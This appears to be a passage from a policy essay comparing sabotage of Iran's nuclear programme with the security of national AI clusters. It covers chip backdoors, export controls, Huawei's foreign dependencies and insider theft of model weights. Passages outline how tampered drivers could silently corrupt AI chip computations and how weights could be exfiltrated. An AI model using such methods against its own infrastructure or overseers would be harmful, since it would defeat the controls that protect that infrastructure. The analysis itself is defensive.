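On the night of 31 January 2018, Mossad agents broke into a warehouse that held records of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. Sanger and Bergman (2018), in *How Israel Stole Iran's Nuclear Secrets*, report that the agents gave themselves 6 hours and 29 minutes and took 50,000 pages and 163 compact discs. Business Today (2026), drawing on a book about the raid, says that the two guards left at around 10 pm and came back at 7 am. The team disabled the alarms at 10:31 pm and cut open six of the 32 safes with blowtorches, having practised on identical safes. The Modern War Institute at West Point adds that the agents had rehearsed in a replica of the building, and that up to 10,000 Iranian police and security staff hunted for them afterwards.

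Israel is proud of having stolen Iran's nuclear archive, so the more dramatic details of the operation deserve some caution, but the theft itself is not in doubt. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team from Harvard's Belfer Center examined samples in Tel Aviv and judged the archive to be real.

Iranian officials took more than three years to admit that Israel had stolen the country's nuclear archive. In April 2021 Mohsen Rezaei, a senior Revolutionary Guards officer and adviser to the Supreme Leader, said that the country suffered from "widespread security pollution". The published text of his interview said that Israel "attempted" to steal the documents, but on camera he said that Israel had stolen them, according to the BESA Center (2021), an Israeli research institute. President Hassan Rouhani confirmed the theft that August in his last speech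 in office (Iran International's *In Last Speech, Beleaguered Rouhani Admits Israel Stole Nuclear Archive*).

No firewall or domestically made controller could have prevented this break-in. The agents knew the guards' hours, the type of safe, and the positions of the alarms and cameras, which suggests long surveillance, an informant or both. Keeping a guard in the building overnight would have been the cheapest safeguard.

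### Two explosions at Natanz

On 2 July 2020 an explosion wrecked the hall at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. *Damage to the Iran Centrifuge Assembly Center (ICAC) at Natanz* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2020) concluded from satellite pictures that the damage was probably irreparable. Their institute estimated that the explosion destroyed nearly three-quarters of the main hall, according to Iran International's *Natanz nuclear site explosion was much more severe than initially reported*. Officials did not at first confirm a cause, but Nour News, an outlet linked to Iran's national security council, called the explosion a deliberate attack. The Arms Control Association cites estimates that the loss could delay Iran's production of advanced centrifuges by two years.

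*Looking for Evidence of the Construction of Iran's New Centrifuge Assembly Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Pabian, 2020) reports that Iran decided that summer to build a replacement underground. The excavation ran into trouble, so Iran also set up an interim assembly site, which it opened in April 2021 (*Video Walk Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center*, Institute for Science and International Security, 2022). Iran could therefore assemble centrifuges at a new site within about nine months, though perhaps not as many as before.

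The second explosion came on 11 April 2021 and cut the power to the underground centrifuges. A centrifuge needs to slow down gradually. If the main supply and the backup fail together, the rotor starts to vibrate as it slows and may break or disintegrate. David Albright, who heads the institute, told The Intercept (2021) that he thought the attackers had aimed to damage the centrifuges this way, because Iran could have repaired the electrical equipment quite quickly if nothing else had been damaged.

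Iranian officials described less damage at Natanz than American and Israeli officials did. Punja reports in *Power failure disrupts Iranian uranium enrichment activity at Natanz, sabotage suspected* that Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic agency, first spoke of an accident in the electricity network and later of an explosion in a control room that caused insignificant structural damage. Iranian officials later admitted that some centrifuges were damaged. Fassihi, Gladstone and Bergman (2021) report in *Blackout Hits Iran Nuclear Site in What Appears to Be Israeli Sabotage* that unnamed American and Israeli intelligence officials claimed Iran would need at least nine months to restore production. Neither side said how many centrifuges were broken.

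The physicist Mehran Mostafavi told IranWire that a virus could have reached the power system through the plant's computer network, so a cyberattack is possible in principle. But both sides described an explosion. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, said physical infiltration was likely because the plant had its own protected power grid and several backups (ASIS International's *Disruption at Iranian Atomic Site Called ‘Nuclear Terrorism’*). Israel's outgoing spy chief later came close to acknowledging both attacks, and Iran named a suspect who had already left the country.

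Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would install 1,000 more centrifuges and enrich uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level yet, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Inspectors' samples confirmed the higher enrichment within eleven days of the attack. The sabotage exposed serious weaknesses in the plant's security but did not stop the programme from advancing.

### Trains and fuel stations

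The attacks on civilian systems were much more public. In July 2021 hackers put false notices of delays and cancellations on railway station boards and told passengers to call the Supreme Leader. A disk-erasing program also disrupted rail operations, according to eSecurity Planet's *The Shadow War*. In August another group published surveillance footage from Tehran's Evin prison, and the head of the prison service apologised for the guards' behaviour.

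That October, hackers disabled the card system Iranians use to pay for fuel and changed digital road signs to read "Khamenei, where is our fuel?" The group that claimed responsibility, Predatory Sparrow, presents itself as an activist group. It struck the fuel stations again in December 2023. Oil minister Javad Owji said the second attack had disrupted about 70 per cent of the stations, and many stations in Tehran had to operate manually, according to Paganini (2023), in *Pro-Israel Predatory Sparrow hacker group disrupted services*.

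A payment system that serves a whole country can't have an air gap, because every station has to connect to it. But the operators had two years after the first attack to separate the regions or prepare a backup for card payments, and the second attack still disrupted most of the country's stations.

### The fire at the steel plant

Predatory Sparrow's most serious known attack on industry came on 27 June 2022. The group claimed to have hit the large steelmakers Khuzestan, Mobarakeh and Hormozgan. As proof, it published footage from a factory camera in which workers walk away from a machine that then spews molten steel and starts a fire. It also released about 20 gigabytes of stolen company data.

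The attackers also posted pictures of the plant's control screens. From one of these, the industrial security firm SCADAfence deduced that Khuzestan used PCS 7, the Siemens package that the Idaho laboratory had arranged to test in 2008. SCADAfence thought the plant probably also used S7-400 controllers, the family that includes the large controller Stuxnet used against the valves at Natanz. An Iranian engineering company, Irisa, had designed and installed parts of the system. The security firm Cyble notes that Irisa's customers include all three steelmakers.

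Nobody has established how the attackers got in. A Mobarakeh employee told IranWire that they came through the company's main server. CCDCOE's *Predatory Sparrow operation against Iranian steel maker (2022)*, a summary by a NATO-affiliated research centre, says the security group Certfa Lab suggested a flaw in another company's software. Omree Wechsler of Tel Aviv University thought the attackers would probably have needed knowledge of the plants from spies, and perhaps physical access, according to The Jerusalem Post. If the flawed software came from Irisa, the attackers would have got into three plants through a single Iranian supplier, but no public evidence shows that the software was Irisa's.

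The extent of the damage is just as unclear. Khuzestan Steel announced it would close "until further notice" because of cyberattacks. Its chief executive, Amin Ebrahimi, said the same day that "the attack was unsuccessful", according to the Associated Press. An employee told IranWire on the Tuesday that the production line was completely closed and would need about two more days. Sources at both Khuzestan and Mobarakeh said the damage would have been worse if electricity limits had not already shut down the lines for the night.

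That explanation is hard to reconcile with a video showing workers and liquid steel. Perhaps most of the plant was idle but one section was still running. The location is also uncertain. Tidy's BBC report *Predatory Sparrow* places the fire at Mobarakeh, while most other accounts place it at Khuzestan. SCADAfence times the footage at just after 3 pm, although Ebrahimi said the attack came at 5:15 am. The opposition activist Nariman Gharib considers the video genuine because workers filmed the same fire from another angle.

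The attackers seem to have waited until the floor was clear, which made experts suspect that a state was responsible. Itay Cohen of the Israeli security firm Check Point said activists were unlikely to have such skill, and his colleagues found code that matched code from the railway attack. Israeli journalists hinted so heavily at their own country's involvement that the defence minister ordered an inquiry into leaks.

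The attack also casts doubt on the 2019 firewall. The communications minister had said it was on every Siemens control system in Iran, so it should have been at Khuzestan. Either it was missing or the attackers got past it, perhaps by sending commands from a trusted computer. Iran has not published an investigation that would show which happened.

### The wars of 2025 and 2026

During the war with Israel in June 2025, Predatory Sparrow attacked Bank Sepah and the cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex. Ynet's *'Predatory Sparrow' hacktivists strike again, targeting Iran’s financial systems* reports that cash machines stopped working. Nobody has confirmed the group's claim that it destroyed all of the bank's data. Kurdistan24's *Predatory Sparrow Hackers Wage Cyberwar on Iran's Financial Infrastructure, WIRED Reports* quotes the Iranian security expert Hamid Kashfi as saying that many civilians could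 not access their money. At Nobitex, the hackers took or destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency and published the exchange's source code.

The same month, Israeli and American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) reports that American military hackers helped to blind Iran's air defences during the American strike. Cyber operations only supported the bombing in this case, and the choice of manufacturer for the controllers at Natanz could not protect the site from bombs.

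The second war began on 28 February 2026 with a larger combined operation. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that space and cyber operations had "effectively disrupted communications and sensor networks". Uren summarises a Financial Times report that Israel had watched through nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. One camera showed where senior officials' bodyguards parked at the compound of the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel used hacked mobile networks and the cameras to confirm that a meeting there was going ahead, then disrupted nearby phones so that nobody could warn the guards of the strike that killed Khamenei.

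Hackers also took over BadeSaba, a popular prayer app, and used it to tell soldiers to lay down their weapons. The app asks for its users' locations, so Uren thinks it was probably most useful to Israel as a source of intelligence.

The account of the cameras rests on anonymous sources, some of them Israeli, who benefit if Iranian leaders believe they are always being watched. If the account is broadly right, the national network failed seriously, because the pictures had to leave the country and Iran's controlled gateways apparently let them through for years. The state also used the cameras to watch its own people, so expanding surveillance had given a foreign spy service more to look at.

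Iran cut off the internet about four hours into the attack. Uren doubts that this was purely a defence against hackers, but he argues that such shutdowns limit what cyber operations can achieve once a war is under way. Bombing also limits them, because officials abandon the routines that the cameras had recorded. But the attackers had achieved the surprise they needed before either limit took effect.

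### Why has nobody repeated Stuxnet?

Iran may have become better at protecting its enrichment plants against malware. After 2010 its engineers knew that a normal reading on a screen could be false and that a contractor's laptop could carry malware. They could compare the code in a controller with a trusted copy, or measure a rotor's speed with a separate instrument. These precautions are inexpensive and do not require Iranian-made controllers. But Iran has not disclosed which of them it uses at Natanz.

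A change in the attackers' aims explains at least as much. Stuxnet's makers needed years of preparation and detailed knowledge of the plant to destroy perhaps 1,000 centrifuges without being noticed. An attacker who no longer minds being noticed can do more damage in one night with explosives. The two methods also need different kinds of help. An engineer can carry in malware unknowingly, but someone has to deliberately bring in a bomb or hide it in a delivery.

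The 2015 nuclear deal probably helped prevent sabotage for a few years. It limited enrichment, which gave the United States less reason for sabotage and left the assembly hall at Natanz running below capacity. But the deal can't explain any lack of sabotage before 2015 or after the United States left it in 2018. Both explosions at Natanz happened after the US withdrawal.

A similar attack may have happened in secret. Inspectors counted centrifuges at the enrichment plants until June 2025, so a loss as large as the one in 2009 and 2010 would probably have appeared in their reports. But a slower attack could have been mistaken for the ordinary failures of Iran's older machines. Inspectors have not counted the centrifuges since June 2025.

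Of these explanations, the change of method has the most direct evidence, because the explosions are on record. Better defence may have helped to cause that change, since explosives would have become more attractive if hackers could no longer get into Natanz. But the same would be true if Israel simply wanted faster results, and outsiders can't tell these motives apart from the explosions alone.

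The hackers who attacked trains and fuel stations wanted publicity. They left mocking messages, published videos and named the Supreme Leader, which fits a campaign to embarrass the government much better than an attempt to slow enrichment. Their attacks therefore don't show that hackers had given up on Natanz.

### The attacks that nobody hears about

A list of known attacks is a poor measure of security, because the public usually doesn't learn about attacks that fail. The number of known successful attacks depends on how many attacks the enemy attempts, how many succeed and how many of those become public. Very different defences can therefore produce the same list, as these invented figures show.

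| | Weak defence | Strong defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 80 |
| Share that succeed | 80 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Successful attacks | 8 | 16 |
| Share that become public | All | Half |
| Known successful attacks | 8 | 8 |

The country with the strong defence has stopped 64 attacks and the other has stopped two, yet a newspaper reader would see no difference. Even a complete count of successful attacks wouldn't show which country has the stronger defence, because the better-defended country has suffered twice as many.

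Iranian officials mostly announce successes that nobody can check, such as the communications minister's claim of 33 million blocked attacks. They could support these claims by publishing evidence, such as malware samples that foreign laboratories could examine. The steel attack is a rare case in which outsiders could test such a claim. Ebrahimi said the attack had failed while his company was announcing that it had closed.

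Officials also hide successful attacks. In 2021 Fereydoun Abbasi, the former nuclear chief, called the April explosion the fifth attack on Natanz. The Iran Times (2021) took this as a sign that the Revolutionary Guards had covered some up. Abbasi mentioned the bombing of an electricity pylon near the plant in 2011, which failed to cut the power. That bombing, Stuxnet and the two explosions make four. The fifth could be the power supplies that blew up in 2006, the sabotage of vacuum equipment that Abbasi had mentioned in 2012, or something that has never become public.

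Public lists of attacks also overrepresent the ones that attackers wanted noticed. Predatory Sparrow advertises what it does, whereas the makers of Flame tried to stay hidden, and Wiper erased the evidence of how it worked. Internet shutdowns can keep news of sabotage from getting out too. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) found that they left significant gaps in what outsiders could learn about Iran's use of AI in wartime.

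### Did the measures help?

The best argument that these measures prevented later sabotage starts with the nuclear programme's progress. Fifteen years after Stuxnet, Iran was running far more advanced centrifuges and had a large stockpile of highly enriched uranium. Covert sabotage had not stopped this, and Iran's enemies eventually resorted to open war. On this view, better security at the plants pushed Israel towards methods that were riskier for its agents and harder to deny. The victim of an explosion also knows at once that something is wrong, whereas Stuxnet left Iranian engineers replacing broken machines for months without knowing why.

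Part of that resilience, though, came from keeping spare centrifuges, opening an interim assembly site and digging into mountains. These steps did not require the measures that officials promoted most, such as Iranian-made controllers, a national network and the arrest of hundreds of suspected spies.

The case against the measures is that attackers kept succeeding in the places the measures were meant to protect. Saboteurs got explosives into Iran's most closely guarded enrichment site twice in just over nine months, after Iran had spent a decade searching for insiders. Hackers got into a plant with Siemens controls three years after a minister had declared such systems protected. Israel reportedly watched the capital through the government's own cameras. Iran also went to great lengths to restrict inspectors and their equipment, but neither has been shown to have played a part in any of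 the attacks in the table.

This second case is stronger for most of the measures, because it rests on attacks that are known to have happened. The exception is the protection of isolated plants against malware. Inspectors were still counting centrifuges during the fifteen years after Stuxnet, and the absence of a second such attack in that time is some evidence that Iran had learned from the first. The most likely reasons are inexpensive changes, such as engineers distrusting what their screens show and closer control over laptops and memory sticks.

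## Could a state wall off its AI clusters from foreign hardware and insiders?

In August 2025 Loongson, a Chinese processor designer, said that the Xiluodu dam had replaced all its German and French programmable logic controllers with Chinese ones, the sort of replacement that Iranian officials had promised for years. Xiluodu is China's third-largest hydropower station, with 18 turbines and a capacity of 13.86 gigawatts. According to The EurAsian Times' *Iran’s Nuke Reactor Attack Spurs China; Ditches German, French PLCs*, the old controllers were Schneider Premium and Siemens S7-300 models. Stuxnet's speed attack had targeted controllers from the S7-300 family.

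The new controllers, the NJ400 series from the Chinese firm Atekon, use Loongson processors and the open-source operating system Linux. The same series already runs at the Three Gorges and Xiangjiaba dams. *China replaces French and German controllers at Xiluodo Dam* (Flin, 2025) reports that the replacement is part of a national policy to protect critical infrastructure from cyber threats and rely less on foreign suppliers. The EurAsian Times connects the replacement with Stuxnet, but Loongson's quoted statement mentions only "independent and controllable technology".

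The news comes from Loongson, which profits when power stations buy its processors. Both reports say the controllers contain Loongson's 3C6000 processor, but the units in the dam probably contain an older chip, because the company introduced the 3C6000 only in July 2025 and the NJ400 was already on show in 2017. Loongson claimed to have replaced the "core control equipment", which may not include the sensors, the motor drives or the engineers' computers.

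If the rest is accurate, China has replaced the controller, its processor and its operating system, which no Iranian firm is known to have done. This is feasible for a country with a modest chip industry because a plant controller needs little computing power. A chip several generations behind the best is good enough and can stay in service for decades. An AI cluster, however, needs the fastest chips its owner can get.

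### An AI cluster beside an enrichment plant

The table pairs the layers of an AI cluster with equipment at Natanz. The pairings and the judgements of how well they match are inferences from how the equipment works, not findings from a published study.

| Layer of the cluster | What it does | Closest counterpart at Natanz | How well the comparison fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Carry out the calculations | Centrifuges | Partly: both work in thousands and break down, but chips are far harder to make |
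| Memory | Feeds data to the chips | Special tubing and other scarce materials | Well: a shortage pushes buyers towards middlemen |
| Networking | Joins the chips so that they work as one machine | Pipes within a cascade, and the plant's network | Partly: a cluster needs far more connections |
| Firmware | Runs each device at the lowest level | Firmware in the Siemens controllers | Closely: the owner can seldom inspect either |
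| Drivers | Pass a program's instructions to the chips | The Step 7 library file that Stuxnet replaced | Closely: both stand between the engineer and the machine |
| Power and cooling controllers | Run pumps, fans and electrical switches | Programmable logic controllers | Very closely: often the same products |

Given Stuxnet, drivers deserve the most attention. An attacker who tampered with one could in principle alter an AI chip's calculations while reporting that everything was normal, much as the worm did to the controllers at Natanz through Step 7.

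The power and cooling controllers are the easiest layer to compare because data centres and factories use the same kinds of product. American agencies warned in April 2026 about Iran-linked attacks on such controllers. Their July update, published by the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3, 2026), adds Siemens and Schneider Electric to the makes under attack. A state that can replace the controllers at Xiluodu can probably replace those in a data centre too, but that would protect only the building's machinery.

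An AI cluster is in some ways easier to protect than a centrifuge hall. Engineers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last good copy after a fault, but they can't restore a broken centrifuge rotor. They can also check for faults by running the same calculation on two different chips and comparing the answers. This check is only useful if the chips don't share the same hidden fault. If every chip and driver in a cluster comes from one domestic supplier, the chips may all give the same wrong answer.

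The comparison fails most clearly because AI chips are much harder to make than centrifuges. Iran could make up for the fragility of its IR-1 centrifuges by building more of them. Very few companies can make competitive AI chips, which also become outdated within a few years because newer chips do much more work with the same electricity. The owner of a walled-off cluster would therefore have to bring in tens of thousands of new chips every few years, and an enemy could tamper with any of those deliveries.

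Repairs would add to the traffic through the wall. If a cluster had 100,000 chips and 5 per cent failed each year (an invented rate), technicians would have to bring in about 14 replacements a day. The chips' drivers would also need regular updates. Natanz changed its controller code much less often, and the attackers still got in through those changes.

### Beijing's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, a chip the company sold in China, and to hand over supporting documents. In the notice, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chips that report their location. It also claimed that unnamed American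 experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips and operating systems, install updates, check device logs and watch for abnormal traffic. Most of this advice is equally useful against ordinary hackers.

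Nvidia, which had a large market to lose, denied the suspicion at once. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in means of disabling its chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the NSA promoted in 1993 that gave the American government a way to read users' messages. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it. This is a good argument against building a backdoor, but it isn't evidence that Nvidia's chips have none.

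The Chinese regulator had better grounds for its questions than the Iranian general who accused Siemens in 2011. American politicians were proposing location checks, and a government plan published that month recommended exploring them. But these proposals don't show that the H20 already had such a feature, and the regulator's notice contains no technical finding about the chip.

Neither side can easily prove whether the chips contain a backdoor. A chip has tens of billions of transistors, and a customer can't work out its design from the finished product. Engineers can watch a cluster's network for unexpected signals, and an air gap would stop a shutdown command from reaching the chips, but neither precaution would stop a hidden timer from disabling them. If a Chinese laboratory did find a flaw in the H20, it would struggle to tell whether the flaw was deliberate, as Crypto AG's customers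 would have.

Security may not have been Beijing's only motive, since doubts about Nvidia help Chinese chipmakers. Geopolitechs notes that Chinese regulators opened a security review of Micron, an American memory maker, in March 2023 and failed the company seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products. Nvidia had not yet faced such a review in the summer of 2025, and a summons is not a penalty under Chinese law.

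### Who is shutting out whom?

A few months later, the Chinese government reportedly required new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, attributes this to two unnamed sources. They said that regulators had ordered projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The sources did not name the regulators and were unsure whether the order applied to the whole country. One said that a project in a north-western province had stopped before construction began.

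Such an order could reach most of the industry. Reuters counted more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data centres since 2021, and most Chinese data centres have received some. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, June 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of data centres with 80 per cent domestic technology. That would still leave a fifth of the technology open to foreign suppliers, which in some layers could be enough to keep the whole network dependent on them.

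Meanwhile, the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have responded partly by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The export control bureau of the American Commerce Department (BIS, 2026) says a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

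Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Computing power counts as significant at 12 million points on an official measure of processing performance, added up across all linked sites. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach that threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

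Nvidia had already begun to limit these rentals itself. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the company's partners faced a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota, and that the black market price of a rack of its B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

| Measure | Who imposed it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Only domestic chips in state-funded data centres | The buyer's government | Reported by unnamed sources, scope unclear |
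| National network with 80 per cent domestic technology | The buyer's government | Reported as a draft |
| Restrictions on sales of advanced chips to China | The seller's government | In force since 2022, with many changes |
| Quota on overseas rentals | The seller | Reported in November 2026 |
| Licences for large-scale remote access | The seller's government | In force since 19 November 2026 |

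These measures make it hard to say why a particular Chinese cluster has no Nvidia chips. Nvidia put its share of China's AI chip market at zero in November 2025, down from 95 per cent in 2022, but that figure does not separate the effects of the two governments' decisions. The company was lobbying Washington for permission to sell more, so it had reason to stress the loss.

It matters for security whether a government gives up foreign chips by choice or is cut off by the seller. A government that chooses can start with its most sensitive sites, keep foreign equipment elsewhere and wait until the domestic product is ready. A buyer that is cut off can't control the timing and may turn to smugglers. *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026), from the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, says that a Chinese national computing centre under American sanctions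 was still obtaining Nvidia products in November 2026. If the report is right, part of the Chinese state was still seeking hardware that other parts distrusted, probably through the kind of indirect purchase that let American agents swap Iran's aluminium tubes.

The two policies also reinforce each other. American restrictions give Chinese officials another reason to distrust American suppliers, and China's ban gives Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. Lifting one policy would not necessarily bring foreign chips back.

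### Foreign parts inside Huawei's chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, benefits most from the move away from Nvidia, but its Ascend 910C was not wholly Chinese. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart several samples and concluded that TSMC of Taiwan had made the dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. TechInsights also found parts from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, and an older type of high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked memory mounted close to the processor that leading AI chips need to work well.

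According to Notebookcheck, Huawei reportedly used a shell company to obtain TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascend chips, despite export controls. TSMC said the die in the new samples was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a more recently made one. Huawei may therefore have been using up old stock.

By late 2026, memory was China's clearest remaining dependence on foreign hardware. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information that Huawei had told some customers to find the memory for their chips themselves. Smugglers were bringing it into China through Hong Kong and using decoy processors.

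A customer who buys a Huawei chip to avoid American backdoors may have to put smuggled Korean memory in it. There is no public evidence that anyone has tampered with this memory. But foreign intelligence services have good reason to watch the brokers, and the customer is as exposed to sabotage as Iran's centrifuge builders were when they bought through middlemen.

### What separation costs

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of what a state would give up by excluding foreign hardware from its AI clusters. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the site's capacity. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which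 chips filled the buildings. Three of the four buildings suited to AI appeared to be operating, with about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

Together these chips give Horinger about the capacity of 81,000 H100s, or about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger is rough, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2 if their figure for that site is right. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

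The gap comes from both the quality and number of the chips. Cottier and Bye rate a 910C at 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 at about 2.5 H100s. By these figures, matching Colossus 2 would take about 450,000 of the newer Nvidia chips or about 1.5 million 910Cs, and Huawei had sold only about 907,000 to all its customers by the end of March 2026.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, describes clusters that link 15,488 chips optically. A Chinese cluster therefore depends more on networking than one with fewer, faster chips, and engineers have more equipment to secure. Huawei also postponed selling the chips abroad because it had so many orders at home.

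The seven per cent figure compares two sites rather than two countries, and American export controls account for much of the difference, so it does not isolate what a state gives up by choosing domestic chips. It also understates what a state would lose through complete separation, because at least some 910Cs contain Taiwanese dies and Korean memory. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million 910B and 910C chips by March 2026, and it had reportedly obtained enough TSMC dies to make more than that. China has not yet shown what a cluster without any foreign parts could do.

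More smuggling would not close the gap either. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese production grows. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia. But Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so Huawei would still produce about a ninth as much computing power. Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) predicts that Huawei will make substantial progress by 2030 but that export controls will probably keep it from catching up.

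How hard it is to do without foreign hardware depends heavily on what the cluster is for. Running a finished model for users is easier than training a new one, which requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has been faster to use Huawei chips for running models than for training them. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis had earlier reported that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Huawei chips had refined an existing DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

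By December, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives the company's figures for a two-hour period. Users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token (a word or part of a word), and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. This is fast enough for a commercial service. But DeepSeek chose the period, and the system had already stored most of the text it needed to process, which greatly reduces the computation needed. The published code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has not tied itself to Huawei.

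Software used to be a larger obstacle. In an older analysis, Epoch AI called the software for Chinese chips bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Shan and Patel (2026) tested a newer Huawei chip for SemiAnalysis. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, they describe its software as mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

For a government, the quality of the models matters most. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may lag competitors by up to nine months. A state that mainly wants a reliable model for its own offices may tolerate that lag, but it is much more serious for one that fears a rival will use AI to develop weapons or better AI. China may fall behind even with Huawei, a large memory industry and decades of investment in chips. Iran has none of these, so a walled-off Iranian cluster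 would need imported chips, bought through middlemen, with domestic equipment around them.

### Could an AI laboratory bear suspicion on the Iranian scale?

The most valuable thing in an AI cluster is the trained model, a file of numbers called weights, which is much easier to carry than the equipment at Natanz. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. By comparison, the records that Mossad took from the warehouse in Tehran weighed half a ton. To steal the model, an insider at an AI laboratory needs only permission to read the file and a way to get it out.

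A government could forbid AI researchers to travel abroad. Such a ban might have prevented Roozbeh Vadi's alleged meetings with Mossad in Vienna, but not the alleged recruitment of a neighbour near Fordow. It would stop researchers from attending conferences and meeting colleagues abroad, and those who value these most might emigrate before it applied to them.

Laboratories can also check their staff's finances and foreign contacts. These checks may reveal someone who is open to bribery, but most of the people they flag will be innocent, as in a nuclear programme. Nationality is an even cruder test. An American laboratory that treated every Chinese-born engineer as a suspect would lose many good researchers and still miss Americans whose debts made them open to bribery.

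Suspicion as intense as Iran's would probably harm an AI laboratory more than an enrichment plant, though this is an inference, since no laboratory is known to have operated that way. Natanz repeats a process that its engineers already understand, so managers can divide the work into small parts and let each person see only one. Training a new model, by contrast, is research. When a training run goes wrong, the fault may lie in the chips, the memory, the network, the drivers or the model's own code, and engineers have to compare what they know about each.

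Replacing foreign hardware makes this sharing more necessary. Shan and Patel point out that Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips, while DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs. DeepSeek's engineers have been adapting their software to the details of Huawei's hardware, and DeepSeek has published much of that work. Strict secrecy between the two companies would have slowed this work, which makes China less dependent on Nvidia.

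Fear of accusation would also discourage staff from reporting problems, as it probably does at Natanz. An engineer who notices that one group of chips keeps producing slightly different results may have found a hidden flaw, but may think it safer to restart the job and say nothing. AI researchers can also find other work more easily than nuclear engineers. An American laboratory can't stop its staff from joining a rival. China could stop its researchers from leaving the country, but that would not make frightened people report their mistakes.

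Laboratories could protect the weights without suspecting everyone. They could require two people to approve every copy, record who opens the file, and limit how much data can leave the cluster. If the limit were one gigabyte a day, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take nearly three years.

Such a limit suits a cluster used only for training, but it would not work for one that serves the public. At DeepSeek's reported speed, and with about four bytes to a token, 10,000 simultaneous answers would send out nearly half a terabyte of legitimate text a day. Someone also has to carry the finished model from the training cluster to the machines that run it. A laboratory would need to guard that transfer as closely as Natanz should have guarded its contractors' laptops. Rules for the transfer apply to everyone, so they can catch a careless engineer as well as a paid spy without relying on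 either to admit wrongdoing.

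## What would walled-off AI clusters mean for monitoring an agreement?

Rules that stop an engineer from stealing a model also stop a foreign inspector from finding out what a cluster is doing. This would matter if governments agreed to limit AI development, for example by capping the computing power used to train a model or requiring safety tests before release. No such agreement exists, but if one did, each government would want to check that the others were complying, because a country that held back alone could fall behind.

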